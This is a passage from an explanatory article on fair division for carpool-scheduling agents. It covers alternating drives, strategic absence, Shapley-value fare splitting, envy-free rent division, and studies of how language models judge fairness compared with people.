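Large groups may do better by keeping accounts in pairs. Each pair of families alternates and needs to remember only who drove last. As Naor points out, nobody then has to trust a central bookkeeper. In *Carpooling in Social Networks*, Fiat, Karlin and colleagues showed that if each person shares rides with at most d others, alternating can keep every gap to about d/2, provided the group chooses carefully who drives first in each pair. On a street of 40 families who share rides only with their next-door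 neighbours, no gap would exceed 1, whereas with one balance per family, a gap could reach 20 if ties were broken badly.

Agents could also swap scheduled drives before they happen. *A Simple Algorithm for Dynamic Carpooling with Recourse* (2024) describes a method that keeps the gap at 3 or less, however many people take part, by reassigning a limited number of drives whenever the list of rides changes. The paper again assumes two people per ride.

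### Staying away when a turn is due

Under Fagin and Williams's method, a family owes no driving for days it doesn't ride. This helps a family with a sick child, but it also lets a family avoid its turn to drive.

D should drive on Thursday, but suppose D's agent says that D's child won't be riding. A and B are tied, each owing 1/12, and A drives. On Friday all four ride, but B now owes 5/12 and D owes 1/4, so B drives. D has ridden on Monday and Friday without driving for anyone.

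D can gain only a limited amount from this trick. Its debt has grown to 1/2 and can never exceed one and a half drives, because the limit of (n − 1)/2 holds for any pattern of attendance, honest or not. D also has to get its own child to school on Thursday, so it may save only the detour. The other members lose more if D leaves the carpool in June still owing drives, or drives only on convenient days and leaves the icy mornings to them.

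The agents could prevent most of this by settling attendance for the whole week on Sunday evening and assigning all the drives at once. Knowing the attendance in advance also makes the turns easier to balance. A family that dropped out later would have to find a replacement for its turn. A parent whose child wakes up with a fever would then have to ask for favours at seven in the morning, so the families may want to let each other cancel a few times without finding a replacement.

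### Splitting the cost of a ride

Some costs depend on how far each person travels. Suppose three people share a taxi that costs 1 per kilometre and drops them off one at a time after 2, 5 and 9 km. If they split the fare equally, each pays 3, but the first passenger could have travelled alone for 2.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, charges each person the average amount they add to the cost. Imagine the passengers joining the ride one by one, in every possible order:

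| Order of joining | First passenger adds | Second adds | Third adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **2.17** | **6.17** |

A shortcut for a single route is to split the cost of each stretch equally among the people still in the car. All three share the first 2 km and pay 0.67 each. The second and third share the next 3 km and pay another 1.50 each, and the third alone pays for the last 4 km.

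Naor proved that Fagin and Williams's 1/k share is also a Shapley value. If the families join in a random order and the first of a day's k riders to join is charged for that day's whole drive, each rider has a 1/k chance of being charged.

The calculation is harder when the route depends on who is in the car, because it needs the cost of the best route for every possible group of passengers. *Fair Sharing* (2019) shows that the shares are easy to compute when the order of the stops is fixed, but that no fast method exists in general unless P = NP. In simulations, the fixed-order shares closely approximated the shares for a car taking the shortest route. With four families, an agent can check all 15 possible groups in an instant.

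### Sharing a holiday house

Rooms in a holiday house differ, and people value them differently. An assignment of rooms and rents is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's rent.

Suppose three families rent a house for $900 and value the rooms as follows:

| | Large room | Medium room | Small room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | $500 | $250 | $150 |
| Family 2 | $400 | $300 | $200 |
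| Family 3 | $350 | $300 | $250 |

If every room cost $300, all three families would want the large one. The best assignment gives family 1 the large room, family 2 the medium and family 3 the small, for a total value of $1,050. Rents of $400, $300 and $200 are envy-free, meaning no family would prefer another room at its rent. But family 1 values its room at $100 more than it pays, while family 2 gains nothing. Rents of $450, $250 and $200 are also envy-free, and every family gains $50.

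The second set of rents is the *maximin* choice, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible. *A polynomial algorithm for maxmin and minmax envy-free rent division* (2020) recounts evidence, presented by Gal and colleagues in 2017, that people notice such differences between envy-free arrangements. Their method ran on Spliddit, a free website that divided rents, taxi fares and chores from 2014 to 2022 (*Multi-Apartment Rent Division*, 2024). More than 60,000 people had used the site by 2017 (*Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, 2017), which shows demand for such rules but not how many users were happy with their rooms.

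An envy-free arrangement always exists if an extra dollar of rent matters equally at every price. That isn't true for a family with only $400 to spend. *Fair Rent Division* (2025) adds budget limits like this. In the example, if family 1 could pay only $400 of its $450 rent, the best envy-free rents would be $400, $275 and $225, and the other two families would each pay $25 more. If family 1's limit were below about $383, it couldn't have the large room without one family envying another.

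Under these rules, a family can sometimes gain by misreporting its valuations. If family 1 knew the others' valuations, it could report $410, $295 and $195 for the three rooms. It would still get the large room, and its rent under the maximin rule would fall from $450 to $390.

Chores are harder to divide fairly without payments. When a house has one blocked drain, whoever clears it will envy the others. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one chore*, requires only that each person's envy would disappear if they dropped one of their own jobs. It is also hard for people to put a number on each job, so *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (2026) studies what a rule can guarantee when people only compare sets of jobs. For example, an agent might ask a parent whether they would rather cook twice or clean the barbecue.

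### Unequal burdens, need and favours

Fagin and Williams count every drive as equal, but one parent may pass the school on the way to work while another has to turn round and drive 20 minutes home. The families could count a long trip as more than a short one, and Bansal and colleagues' limit still holds when rides have different weights. But each ride has the same weight whoever drives it, so the weights don't account for a drive that is easy for A and exhausting for B. The 1/k share also doesn't account for a family with two children taking up two seats.

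Naor's second requirement doesn't allow for differences in need. Suppose D's parent is having medical treatment and can't drive for a month. If the others excuse D but still carry its child, each of them owes 1/3 of a drive per day instead of 1/4. This breaks the requirement, because D has the same attendance as the others but a smaller share. Most neighbours would probably excuse D anyway. An agent that enforced the balance would serve its family badly, even though it applied the rule correctly.

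Favours can also make up for an inconvenient plan. In the original carpool, leaving at 7:45 gave the three families 4, 6 and 5 points. Family 1 might object that it always gets its second choice, and propose using each family's favourite time for one term in three. The averages would be 4.67, 3 and 5. Family 1 would gain less than a point per term, family 2 would lose half its benefit, and the total would fall from 15 to 12.67. It would be better to keep 7:45 and have the others take over a few of family 1's drives. Trading favours this way requires the agents to keep a record across different kinds of plan, which CalBench's measure of uneven burdens doesn't test because each game is independent. It also gives every family a reason to exaggerate its inconvenience.

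### Do language models divide things as people would?

A family might leave such judgements to its agent. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models and 150 people judged the same divisions. Each model and person played one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure, and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. The small Phi-4 matched people's answers most often, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, matched them 61% of the time.

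Those figures understate how well the models did, because people also disagreed with each other. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the most common human answer 68% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 82% of the time.

The models were also less generous than people, and stricter about weaker standards of fairness. They often accepted swaps that helped themselves and hurt nobody. Some people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. An agent that behaved this way would be unlikely to offer to drive for a sick neighbour unless its family had told it to. The study didn't test need or merit, and it involved dividing treasure rather than chores.

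In *Outraged AI* (2025), four older models were similarly strict. They punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as readily as one of 20 to 10, while people punished more as the split became more unequal. A carpool agent this strict might complain about a balance of 1/12 of a drive.

Models acting as neutral planners have made a different mistake. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four 2024 models to divide goods among several people. The models rarely chose the division that left everyone about equally satisfied, though human participants often did, and only GPT-4o made good use of money to even things out. When they could pick from a list of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. They seem to have had trouble finding that division themselves, so it may help to have ordinary software work out the options first.

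Equal amounts are easier to work out than equal satisfaction, but they can be wasteful. In a task designed by Albayaydh and Zhao, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, and each agent values a different good twice as highly as the other. Halving everything yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent the good it prefers yields 400. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds they could have reached a better result. A carpool would be similarly wasteful if every family drove one Friday in four when D would happily drive every Friday in exchange for never driving on a Monday.

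Models may also give less weight to past behaviour than people do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), participants had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney. One patient had harmed their own health but since stopped. About 68% of people chose the other patient, compared with 9% of responses from reasoning models and 25% from other models. Allocating a kidney is very different from sharing school runs, and many people would agree with the models about the kidney. But a family that thinks D's missed turns should count against D when the group next divides the driving may need to tell its agent so.
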